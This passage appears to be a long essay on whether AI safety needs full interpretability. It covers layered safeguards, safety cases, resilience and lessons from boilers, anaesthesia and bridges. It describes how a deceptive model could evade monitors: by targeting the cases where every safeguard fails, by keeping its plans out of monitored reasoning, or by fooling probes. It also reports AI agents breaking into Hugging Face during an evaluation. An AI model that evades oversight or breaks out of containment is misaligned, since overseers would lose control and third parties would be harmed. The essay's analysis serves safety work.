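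The team thinks a network has some fairly readable structure, which accounts for its main tendencies, and a long tail of messier rules that also matter for its performance. Past successes came from the readable part. The team is willing to use strategies that either ignore the messy part or limit its effects. Ignoring it is dangerous if a catastrophe could start there. Limiting its effects is more like fitting a boiler with a relief valve, which limits the pressure the flame can create.

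The team wants some people to keep trying to reverse-engineer networks, and regards that work as one bet among many. It says it has given up on complete understanding but not on safety, because it thinks people can make advanced AI go well without understanding it fully. That depends on whether several incomplete methods cover each other's gaps.

### The arithmetic of layered safeguards

Engineers call this arrangement defence in depth: several safeguards, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Suppose a developer has three, and each misses 10 per cent of dangerous cases. If they are independent, learning that one has missed a case does not change the chance that the others miss it too. The chance that all three miss it is then:

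0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Together they miss 0.1 per cent of cases, or one in a thousand, although no single safeguard does better than one in ten.

Now suppose that 2 per cent of cases defeat all three safeguards through one common cause. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In the remaining 98 per cent of cases the safeguards fail independently, each with probability m. If c is the share of cases with the common cause, then n safeguards together miss:

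M = c + (1 − c)mⁿ

The second term shrinks as the developer adds safeguards, but M can never fall below c. To keep each safeguard's overall miss rate at 10 per cent, m has to be about 8.2 per cent. This gives:

| Number of safeguards | Missed if all are independent | Missed if 2% of cases defeat them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.65% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.00% |

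With three safeguards, the common cause makes the miss rate about 20 times as high. Adding a fourth safeguard of the same kind would barely lower that rate, while halving the common cause would roughly halve it. The developer could easily overlook the problem when testing each safeguard separately, because each one still misses exactly 10 per cent of cases. The difference appears only in which cases they miss together. After two of these safeguards have missed a case, the third misses it about 77 per cent of the time.

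To rely on the lower figure, a developer needs to know what makes each safeguard fail, and whether the same thing could make the others fail. This is much less than a full account of the model, but more than a list of success rates. Behavioural tests, for example, may all fail together against a model that recognises tests. Nanda hopes that interpretability will help because its errors are less related to those of behavioural tests. That is plausible, since a model that changes its answers during a test may not change the activations that a probe reads. But if researchers labelled the probe's training examples by watching how the model behaved in tests, a model that fooled the researchers in those tests could have made the probe unreliable too.

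The calculation also assumes that dangerous cases arise independently of the safeguards, which might not hold for a deceptive model. If the model could recognise the 2 per cent of cases in which every safeguard fails, it could misbehave only in those, and the safeguards would miss nearly everything it did. If it could not recognise them, it would face about a 98 per cent chance of being caught each time it misbehaved. This is why Nanda wants a combination of methods that makes deception harder and riskier for the model, even though he can't guarantee detection. The developer then needs to understand how the safeguards fail and what information the model has about them.

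### Studying a model's large-scale properties

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, goes further than Nanda. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he and Laura Hiscott argue that researchers have been looking for understanding at the wrong level. An AI model is a complex system, with a huge number of parts that affect one another through many weak connections. Such systems have properties that a few of their parts would not have. Meteorologists forecast the weather without following every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a person's actions neuron by neuron.

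Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that an explanation short enough to hold in mind could capture what an advanced model does. The model's weights fill terabytes, whereas such an explanation might fill a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte, or about a billionth of the size. If a paragraph were enough, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model in the first place. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who similarly argued in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether a picture contains a pedestrian, people would have solved that problem long ago.

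Counting gives a good reason to doubt that a short explanation could cover everything a model does. A one-kilobyte paragraph holds about 8,000 bits, so at most 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ different explanations can fit in one. There are vastly more possible terabyte files, so nearly all of them have no description that short. A trained model is not a typical file, and some of it may be redundant, but it would still be surprising if a paragraph were enough.

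A short explanation can still be enough for one part or property of a model, as it was for InceptionV1's curve detectors. Similarly, "the pressure never exceeds 8 bar" is a complete statement of what matters about a boiler's pressure, though a description of every molecule of steam would be enormously long. A useful explanation also doesn't have to fit in anyone's head. Engineers consult drawings of a power station that none of them could memorize. The argument from size therefore does not settle whether a large team, with AI to help it, could use a very long explanation.

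Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to a trait such as honesty, and then strengthens or weakens them. Hendrycks reports that he and his colleagues have used it to make models more honest and harder to attack. To support the approach, he and Hiscott point out that models often behave much the same overall after researchers remove entire layers. They take this as a sign that a network's organisation matters more than its individual parts. They call the returns from mechanistic interpretability "roughly nonexistent", which is harsher than Nanda's view, though he has given up the same goal.

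Hendrycks and Hiscott's most important point for safety is that a compressed explanation of a model leaves out exceptions, which are often the dangerous cases. Much of a model's complexity exists to deal with unusual cases for which no simple rule gives the right answer. They quote the psychologist Bob Rehder, who found that people looking for explanations tend to search for general patterns and may overlook exceptions.

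Hendrycks and Hiscott use this point against mechanistic explanations, but it also applies to their own approach. A single pattern that stands for honesty compresses a model even more than a circuit does. If researchers find that pattern by comparing examples of honest and dishonest answers, it may miss a kind of dishonesty that none of the examples contained. The experiments with missing layers don't address this problem either, because a model could keep its overall behaviour while changing what it does in one case out of 10,000.

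A defender of representation engineering could reply that it changes the model as well as describing it. Weakening a tendency to deceive might reduce deception even in situations that nobody has examined. This could be true, but researchers would need evidence from unusual situations to know it. The defender could also point out that an incomplete mechanistic account may omit the same exceptions. That is correct, so the problem of exceptions gives little reason to prefer either approach, since it applies to any incomplete description that people treat as complete.

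Large-scale knowledge seems to be good enough in meteorology partly because forecasters rely on laws such as the conservation of energy, which hold in a hurricane as well as on a calm day. Forecasters can also compare their forecasts with the weather every morning. The fitter who sized the boiler's relief valve used the same law to find a limit that no flame could exceed. The patterns that researchers have found in AI models are statistical, and nobody has found a law of honesty that holds in every conversation. Someone who studies a model from the top down therefore needs another way to limit the harm that exceptions to these patterns can do.

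### Claiming safety for one use at a time

A developer can also make up for partial understanding by claiming less. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) tie a safety case to deployment in a given context, so the argument need not cover everything a system might do elsewhere. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it poses no unacceptable risk. When Anthropic published sketches of such arguments in 2024, it said that a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible. A safety case should ideally bound the probability of catastrophe.

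In September 2026 OpenAI applied this idea to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model attempts tasks and training adjusts its weights according to its scores. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could easily make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

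The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* notes that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the later use of a model by staff or customers. This narrow scope makes the argument easier. Suppose a developer claims only that a model will do no serious harm outside the company's computers during one training run. The developer needs to know what the model can reach from those computers, how good it is at breaking out, and whether anyone would notice in time, but not whether the model would be honest with a customer.

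But a narrow claim stops applying when the conditions change, and the developer needs a new argument. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes separate reviews before a model moves from research to use by employees, and from there to the public. During training, when OpenAI is less sure of a model's alignment, it depends more on isolating and monitoring the model. It relies more on alignment later, when the model has wider access. This order makes sense because it limits reliance on alignment while the evidence for it is weakest.

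It also means OpenAI has to be right about its containment. In July 2026 its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone. A full account of the agents' circuits might have warned the company, but so might a better account of the gaps in its own systems. OpenAI now uses several layers of protection and evaluates them in combination, but the layers could still share a weakness. Its monitoring works best on models that put their intentions into their written reasoning, so an unexpectedly capable model might both find a way out and leave its plan out of that reasoning. OpenAI also has its strongest models look for gaps in the containment, but models with similar training could overlook the same gap.

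Bu Shuqing reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, that the guidelines require a colleague to look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissent, which the training team must answer. Any of the senior reviewers can veto the run, and OpenAI must be ready to pause it if a new discovery undermines the case. This process resembles Bloomfield and Rushby's search for defeaters.

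Dissenters can raise only the problems they think of. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he still worries about the habit of enumerating risks. He thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but doubts they would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. His worry is reasonable, since colleagues could check every item on a list of a boiler's dangers without noticing that it omits low water.

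Outside assessors may think of things that a company's staff do not. OpenAI signed agreements with four of them in November 2026. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that one, Apollo Research, will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. It will assess four claims:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
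- Demanding tests do not bring out subversion.
- The models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
- The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

Apollo can gather evidence on each of these claims without fully understanding any model. But all four could be true and a model could still cause harm after its release, if it encountered an opportunity that neither the tests nor OpenAI's employees had given it. The fourth claim would matter most then, but it means only that someone could detect the reasoning, which doesn't help if nobody is looking. This claim also requires the most understanding, because Apollo has to judge how a model would reason about doing something that, if the other three claims are true, nobody has seen it do.

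OpenAI itself does not think this approach would work for every possible system. On 30 November it proposed that the industry limit how far AI can surpass human abilities, and that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company warned people might struggle to control a system that far exceeded their understanding, even if its designers meant it to follow human intentions. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. On this view, partial understanding is enough only up to some level of capability, and developers have to find that level before they pass it.

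## The case for relying on experience and safeguards

Some people would rely even less on understanding how a system works. They think engineers make a technology safe mainly by using it, starting where failures do little harm and correcting what goes wrong, while institutions limit the damage.

### Refining machines by using them

Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, defended this view by comparing AI to turbojets. According to a BBC report cited by TechSpot, he said that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Turbojets did not exist yet, and neither does human-level AI, but engineers eventually made turbojets extremely reliable. LeCun has also written that engineers make turbojets, cars and rockets reliable by continuous refinement, not by simply "solving" safety.

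LeCun is right that people cannot design detailed safeguards for a machine whose design they don't know. But his comparison with turbojets doesn't show how much engineers had to understand before the engines became safe. They could run an engine on a test stand until it broke and then study the pieces, using much better theories of heat and metals than anyone has of neural networks.

LeCun also doesn't expect refinement to make every design safe. In the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*, he called current generative AI "not very controllable". In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), he proposed a different kind of AI that would plan its actions and be "steerable and safe". He wants engineers to refine a machine designed to be controllable, whereas most AI companies are refining language models.

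Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that interpretability is neither sufficient nor necessary for alignment. People already hold corporations and complex software to specifications, regulations and contracts without fully understanding them. Like Hendrycks and Hiscott, he doubts that a description simple enough to understand would be accurate enough to rely on. The comparison with corporations is only partly reassuring, because corporations consist of people, whose motives are familiar and whom courts can punish.

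Barak also gives a good reason to doubt that AI can follow the same path as turbojets. Only about one commercial flight in 16 million now has a fatal accident, but deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall by a factor of about 100, halving roughly every seven and a half years. Barak thinks AI might go from the equivalent of a bicycle to that of a spaceship in a decade. Continuous refinement could therefore work for AI but still be too slow.

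### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, developed the fullest version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI normal in the way that electricity and the internet are. They think it may transform society, but over decades, and that people can stay in control of it without a technical breakthrough. In their view, AI's benefits and risks arise mainly when organisations deploy it. Before a new capability affects the world, companies have to build products and customers have to change how they work, which gives people many chances to intervene.

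Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations want to see a record of success before they trust a system with anything important. For example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might break traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put a similar system in charge of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor also examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit a crime. They found that most used simple statistical methods that are decades old, and they think safety is a major reason.

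Gradual deployment catches systems that fail openly, but a deceptive system could behave well until the stakes were high. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an important but ordinary engineering problem. They say developers can use AI to detect it, examine a model's internals, and rely on defences outside the model. Their reply depends mostly on the outside defences, with a modest role for interpretability.

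Those defences are most convincing against misuse. Suppose a criminal asks a model for a persuasive email. The same text could be an advertisement or a trick for stealing passwords, depending on what the sender does with it, so even someone who fully understood the model could not tell which it was. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training help whether a model or a person wrote the email. The argument is weaker when a model causes harm on its own initiative, because the relevant facts may then be inside the model.

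Narayanan and Kapoor's general strategy is resilience, which means acting in advance to limit any harm that occurs. They recommend early-warning systems, compulsory incident reporting, and circuit breakers, which stop an operation automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. Stock markets adopted new circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading may have played a part.

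Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) have since qualified their view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they stressed that AI's social effects are hard to predict and that parts of their framework might eventually need revision. They also argued that many limits on AI's power should lie outside AI systems, so that a system could not escape them by improving its own design.

In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their reply published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, acknowledges that attackers can do harm without the slow adoption that delays AI's economic effects. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that governments have done too little to build resilience, and that schools, hospitals and power grids face real risks.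 They still prefer resilience to limiting who can obtain powerful models. They think freely available models are only months behind the best ones, so such limits would delay access only briefly.

Two months later, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity. His example was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make better AI systems. He said he was not very worried about it, but the exception is large, because recursive self-improvement is one way the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares fear might arrive.

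The revised argument supports the claim that institutions could absorb many of AI's failures if they prepared, but it gives much less support to the claim that they will.

### Redesign that never finishes

In *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025), Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, describes how engineers might prepare a single system for failures they cannot foresee. He starts from ordinary safety engineering. Engineers working on a self-driving lorry decide where it will operate and list what could go wrong in each situation, such as a car cutting in from the left. They then set an acceptable level of risk, perhaps one death in 100 million hours, and design and test the lorry to meet it.

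Machine learning fits this process badly because developers often train on whatever data they can find. Statistical guarantees about the trained system apply only to conditions like those in the data. Dietterich wants engineers to search deliberately for dangerous cases. He cites AdvSim, a program by Wang and colleagues that alters the paths of simulated vehicles to create dangerous situations for a self-driving system. These changes made collisions nearly five times as common. After the researchers retrained the system on the new cases, it still collided in 17.7 per cent of them, though these cases were designed to be difficult.

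No search will find every hazard, so Dietterich also treats safety as a problem of control, following the engineer Nancy Leveson. The controller includes everyone who builds, runs and regulates the system. They have to respond to disturbances such as unforeseen conditions and budget cuts, and they should count anomalies and near misses to get warnings before anyone is hurt.

Some near misses are hard to recognise. Suppose a pedestrian sees a self-driving car coming and jumps out of the way. The car's records show that it kept the required two metres from him, so someone would discover the danger only by asking what would have happened if he had stood still. Automatic anomaly detection can also miss things. Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six classes of images and then showed it images from four new classes. The network's internal representation grouped many of the new images with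 familiar ones, which made it a poor basis for detecting that they were new.

People have to redesign a system when they find a new kind of failure, so Dietterich wants to keep the design process "on standby" for as long as the system is in use. He also says that identifying which components caused a failure requires a causal model of the system. A boiler inspector who finds overheated plates can trace the damage to low water, but the cause of a language model's mistake may be spread across billions of weights. Redesign therefore still requires understanding, though engineers can gain much of it later and concentrate on failures that have occurred.

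### Reliability in place of explanation

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) that people can be justified in trusting the results of computer simulations even when nobody can follow the process that produced them. They accept that simulations are opaque in Humphreys's sense, but they adapt reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. On this theory, someone can know by looking that it is raining without knowing how eyes work.

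Durán and Formanek call their version computational reliabilism. They describe four kinds of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- Verification and validation: researchers check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results agree with measurements.
- Robustness: the results survive changes to the model's assumptions.
- Track record: similar simulations have succeeded or failed in the past.
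- Expert knowledge: specialists judge whether the methods suit the problem.

Several of these checks require some knowledge of how the simulation works, so computational reliabilism asks for more than a good record.

The generality problem, a long-standing objection to reliabilism, matters for safety. A process is reliable only over some class of cases, and any one case belongs to many classes. A language model might be reliable over all the requests it receives, taken together, but unreliable over the few that give it a chance to escape supervision.

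Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, makes a related argument from medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. London adds that plausible theories about how treatments work have sometimes led doctors to use ones that did not help. Requiring AI to be explainable, even when that makes it less accurate, could therefore harm patients. He would instead require careful evidence that a system performs well at a stated task, and restrict its use to that task.

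The case then depends on the quality of the evidence. A sepsis-prediction tool sold by Epic, a medical-records company, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay explains that the tool had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Better testing would have exposed the problem without anyone examining how the tool worked, as London could reply, but someone who knew what the tool relied on could have seen the problem before any hospital used it.

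London's argument is strongest where errors harm patients one at a time, because researchers can stop a trial when the results are bad. They may not get that chance with a system whose first serious error would be a catastrophe.

### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

Researchers who study organisations have long disagreed about whether good management can make up for gaps in understanding. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, however careful the staff are. In a complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that one event quickly leads to another, leaving people little time or slack to intervene.

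Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Workers clearing a blocked filter accidentally let water into an air line, which stopped the pumps supplying water to the steam generators. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened as it should have but then failed to close. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators thought it had closed. Cooling water was escaping, but a gauge led them to think there was too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted.

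The Three Mile Island plant was complex because a fault in a filter could combine with a stuck valve and a misleading indicator light. It was tightly coupled because a reactor core keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so the operators could not pause the plant to work out what was happening. A university is also complex, but a problem in one department can usually wait. Perrow warned that adding safety devices can make a system more complex, and the stuck valve at Three Mile Island was itself a safety device.

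He also thought that the two properties make conflicting demands on an organisation, because complexity requires people on the spot to use their judgement, while tight coupling requires everyone to follow rehearsed procedures. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, researchers at Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to manage both, including air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers. Planes may land on a carrier about a minute apart, on a deck crowded with fuel and weapons. The crew normally follows a strict hierarchy, but under pressure decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem. Even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Several people watch each operation so one can catch another's mistake.

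The psychologist Karl Weick, who also studied these organisations, described them as preoccupied with failure, meaning that their members treat small lapses as signs that something larger may be wrong. Dietterich draws on work by Weick and his colleagues when he recommends counting anomalies and near misses.

Perrow's accident reconstructions show that small faults can combine in ways nobody foresaw, but not how often this happens, because they leave out the times when people noticed the combination and stopped it. His theory is also hard to refute, since a plant with a clean record might still have an accident.

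The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records. Their work shows that people can run hazardous operations for years with few disasters, but not that the habits the researchers observed were responsible, because organisations with worse records might have the same habits. The crews they studied also knew their equipment very well, so the carriers are evidence that good organisation adds to technical understanding, but not that it can replace it.

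Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested both theories on the US nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The absence of accidental nuclear war seems to favour the high-reliability researchers, but Sagan found many close calls, including some that safeguards had helped cause. In 1968 a bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed near an early-warning base in Greenland. Its mission was to watch the base, so that commanders would know whether a loss of contact meant an attack. Sagan also found that people hid or played down mistakes to protect themselves, which made those mistakes harder for others to learn from. His evidence makes a record without disasters much less reassuring, though it doesn't prove that a disaster was inevitable.

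### Whether warnings come first

Experience can make a system safe only if early failures are visible and survivable. Suppose a system has, on average, r near misses for every catastrophe, and people notice a fraction v of them. The average number of warnings before the first catastrophe is:

W = v × r

If there are 300 near misses for every catastrophe and people notice one in ten, they can expect about 30 warnings. They will get almost none if the system's failures look like successes, because they will notice almost none of the near misses. They will also get almost none, however closely they watch, if the system's first serious failure is likely to be catastrophic, because there will be almost no near misses to notice.

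Monitoring can help people notice more failures. Barak thinks detection matters more than prevention in the most dangerous cases, because an attacker needs to get past a model's refusals only once but has to avoid detection on every request.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was visible and survivable. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected the intrusion largely with its own AI. The company found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. But OpenAI's agents broke in during an evaluation, which suggests that AI can pose risks before organisations deploy it.

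People also need time to act on a warning before a worse failure follows. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes exercises in April and June 2025 in which participants responded to an imagined loss of control at an AI company. The exercises showed that existing methods of monitoring and response lag well behind what AI models can do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for AI's capabilities to improve more slowly so that work on preventing risks "has time to keep up". Slower progress would give people more time to learn from each failure, provided they noticed it.

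## What the history of engineering shows

Steam boilers and general anaesthetics became far safer while people still misunderstood how they worked. The Tacoma Narrows bridge, the Comet airliner and the Castle Bravo bomb test ended in disaster because of something their designers did not know. At Chernobyl, some of the reactor's designers knew about a dangerous flaw, but the operators did not.

### Steam boilers

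American steamboat crews in the early nineteenth century knew from experience that boilers tended to explode when the water ran low, but they did not know why. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes two popular theories. In one, water in a hot boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen exploded. In the other, fresh water pumped into a boiler full of very hot steam flashed into vapour at enormous pressure.

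In 1830 the steamboat Helen McGregor exploded near Memphis, killing about 60 people. The US Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and showed that two theories about why boilers exploded were wrong. They found that adding water lowered the steam pressure, that adding more lowered it further, and that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure. But few people on the rivers read their report, and confusion about the causes lasted until at least the late 1840s.

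Steamboats became much safer in the meantime. The table gives averages of the yearly rates that Langlois and colleagues report for the western rivers, counting miles travelled by passengers and crew.

| Years | Explosions per million person-miles | Deaths per million person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 0.044 | 0.24 |
| 1848–52 | 0.008 | 0.11 |
| 1853–57 | 0.002 | 0.02 |

The rate of steamboat boiler explosions had fallen by about four fifths before Congress passed an effective safety law in 1852. Much of the decline came from small improvements made by craftsmen. On early boats, the main drive shaft worked the pump that fed water to the boiler, so the pump stopped when the boat docked, though the fire kept burning. Most explosions happened at or near docks. The "doctor pump", which came into wide use shortly before 1852, kept the water flowing while the boat stood still. Its makers needed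 to know that low water was dangerous, but they could be wrong about the reason.

The 1852 law required a yearly test in which an inspector filled the boiler with water and raised the pressure to one and a half times the working pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler would split without exploding. The test could reveal that a boiler was too weak even if nobody could explain why. The law also required locked safety valves and let inspectors license engineers.

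Langlois and colleagues estimate that without the law there would have been more than four times as many explosions per person-mile in 1853, but only about 1.7 times as many in 1860. The law may therefore have sped up an improvement that was already under way. An earlier law, passed in 1838, had no detectable effect. It gave inspectors no criteria and paid them a fee for each boiler, and many inspections were cursory or fraudulent.

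Factory owners later went through much the same process. According to *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*, the insurer HSB's account of its own past, boilers in America exploded almost once every four days in the 1850s. The company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured and stood to lose money if they burst. *Steam*, an old handbook on boilers, reports that the company's inspectors found 24,944 fractures at or near plate seams, 11,259 of them already dangerous.

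Boilers kept exploding despite insurance. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* counts 170 explosions and 259 deaths in 1880, and Hartford's records show 365 explosions in 1897. Industry was using more boilers, and at higher pressures. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state responded with boiler laws in 1908, according to *Engineering History*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). ASME published its own boiler code in 1915, and most states later made it law.

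Catastrophic boiler explosions are now extremely rare. Safety in Engineering's *Learning from ignorance* (2022) describes the progress as largely empirical for many decades, as designers and operators learned from accidents. They built high-pressure boilers before they had a sound understanding of how boilers fail. They gained that understanding gradually, and never needed to understand the fire fully.

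### General anaesthesia

In October 1846 the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient in Boston while a surgeon removed a tumour from his neck. Doctors soon learned how much ether or chloroform to give and which signs showed that a patient was deeply unconscious. They did not know how either drug worked or, at first, how easily it could kill. In January 1848 a 15-year-old girl in northern England, Hannah Greener, died under chloroform during an operation on a toenail.

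Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Charles Overton independently found that anaesthetics that dissolve more easily in olive oil are more potent, which suggested that they act on the fatty membranes of nerve cells. In 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that anaesthetics also interfere with a purified firefly protein when no fat is present. Researchers now think many anaesthetics act mainly on proteins that control signals between nerve cells, though some, such as ketamine, act mainly on different proteins from most others. They still debate how these effects produce unconsciousness.

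Deaths from anaesthesia still fell sharply. Henry Beecher and Donald Todd studied nearly 600,000 anaesthetics given at ten American hospitals between 1948 and 1952, and found that anaesthesia contributed to about one death in every 1,560 cases. In 2012 Daniel Bainbridge and colleagues pooled studies from many countries and found that deaths caused by anaesthesia alone had fallen from 357 per million anaesthetics before the 1970s to 34 per million in the 1990s and 2000s.

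Doctors made anaesthesia safer partly by studying how patients died. Some patients stopped breathing or received too little oxygen. Others died because a breathing tube came loose or went into the gullet instead of the windpipe. In 1978 Jeffrey Cooper and colleagues found that human error played a part in 82 per cent of the preventable incidents that anaesthetists described to them. Manufacturers made connectors that would not fit the wrong gas supply, and hospitals adopted monitors that measure the oxygen in a patient's blood and the carbon dioxide in the breath. Drugs and training also improved.

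It is hard to say how much each change contributed. In a trial of blood-oxygen monitors with 20,802 patients, published in 1993, staff with monitors detected low oxygen about 19 times as often as staff without them, but no fewer of their patients died. The trial was too small to show whether the monitors prevent deaths, because at a rate of 50 deaths per million, a group of 10,000 patients would have about half a death on average.

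Anaesthetists could make progress because they understood breathing and circulation much better than consciousness. They could watch for the events that lead to death and correct them within minutes, whatever the drug was doing in the brain. They also had a great many cases to learn from, including those in which patients died.

### The Tacoma Narrows bridge

Leon Moisseiff, who designed the Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge in Washington state, knew how to calculate the effects of traffic, the bridge's own weight and a steady wind. He did not know how a very light, narrow deck would move in the wind. *The 30 year failure cycle* (Brady, 2013) compares the bridge with New York's George Washington Bridge. The Tacoma span was 72 times as long as it was wide, more than twice the ratio in New York, and its deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the New York bridge.

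The bridge opened in July 1940 and was soon moving up and down in ordinary winds. On 7 November, in a wind of 42 miles per hour, the deck began to twist instead, and the central span fell. The deck could have borne a much stronger steady push. The trouble was that each twist changed the flow of air in a way that made the next twist larger. In a simple model the angle of twist, θ, obeys:

I θ″ + (c − a) θ′ + k θ = 0

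Here, I is the deck's resistance to changes in its rotation, k is its stiffness, c is the friction that damps the motion, and a is the air's tendency to reinforce it. As the wind rises, a can grow. When a exceeds c, each swing is larger than the one before, even in a steady wind. Strengthening the deck against a steady wind does not remove this danger.

Engineers rebuilt the Tacoma Narrows Bridge with deep trusses that stiffened the deck, and tested models of it in a wind tunnel before it opened in 1950. Robert Scanlan and John Tomko did not publish their influential method for calculating the forces on a twisting deck until 1971, and even that method relies on wind tunnel measurements. Once engineers knew to look for twisting, they could prevent it before they could calculate the airflow that caused it.

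Engineers could have known about the danger of wind before the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed. Storms had wrecked suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, and John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, added stays and stiffening trusses because of them. Brady explains that these precautions worked so well that later engineers stopped thinking about the danger and gradually left them out of their designs. In the years before the collapse, several new bridges moved in the wind, some alarmingly.

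### How success leads designers too far

The British engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker thought that other bridges had failed in a similar way. They examined 143 structural accidents and in 1977 described a pattern in several of the best-known bridge collapses. Engineers would adopt a new type of bridge, build it successfully, then make later ones longer or lighter. Eventually something that had hardly mattered in the early bridges made a later one collapse. Sibly and Walker called this the "unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour".

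Galileo noticed that enlarging a structure can make it fail. An article published by the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC, 2006) includes his stories of ships and obelisks that broke when builders copied the shape of smaller ones. If a builder makes every dimension s times as large, the weight grows as s³ but the area of material carrying it grows only as s², so the stress from the structure's own weight grows in proportion to s. If that stress is a tenth of the material's strength in a small structure, it equals the full strength in one ten times the size.

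The Dee Bridge in England shows how the record of earlier bridges can mislead. It carried a railway on iron beams, and its spans of almost 100 feet were the longest of their type. According to Henry Petroski's article in American Scientist (2004), the government inspector disliked the design but virtually admitted passing it because similar bridges seemed to have succeeded. It collapsed in 1847. Its wrought-iron ties, which engineers had thought strengthened it, had put additional compression and bending into the cast-iron beams.

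The Tay Bridge in Scotland fell in 1879 with a train on it, during a storm whose winds may have pushed on it five times as hard as its engineer had allowed for. The Quebec Bridge, intended to have the longest span of its type, collapsed during construction in 1907, and 11 of the 86 workers on it survived. In 1970 two bridges made of steel boxes collapsed during construction. Firth's *Learning from history* puts the deaths at 35 in Melbourne and four in Wales.

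Sibly and Walker's explanation was that engineers remembered a method but forgot the assumptions behind it, and so lost track of the range in which it was valid. That range matters because fifty sound bridges are good evidence that a fifty-first of the same size and design will stand, but much weaker evidence that one twice as long will. An engineer who knows why the first fifty stood can better judge which changes matter.

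Sibly and Walker started with collapses and left out bridges that succeeded, so their evidence does not show how often extending a method ends badly. Benjamin Baker and John Fowler's Forth Bridge, completed in Scotland in 1890, also went well beyond ordinary practice, and it still carries trains. They had the Tay disaster in mind and designed the bridge for very strong winds.

### The de Havilland Comet

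The Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. Its designers knew that the pressurised cabin had to be strong, and they tested part of it at twice its working pressure. They also knew about fatigue, the cracking of metal under repeated loads. But they did not know how high the stresses were near the corners of windows and other openings, and they thought a cabin that could survive the pressure test would also resist fatigue.

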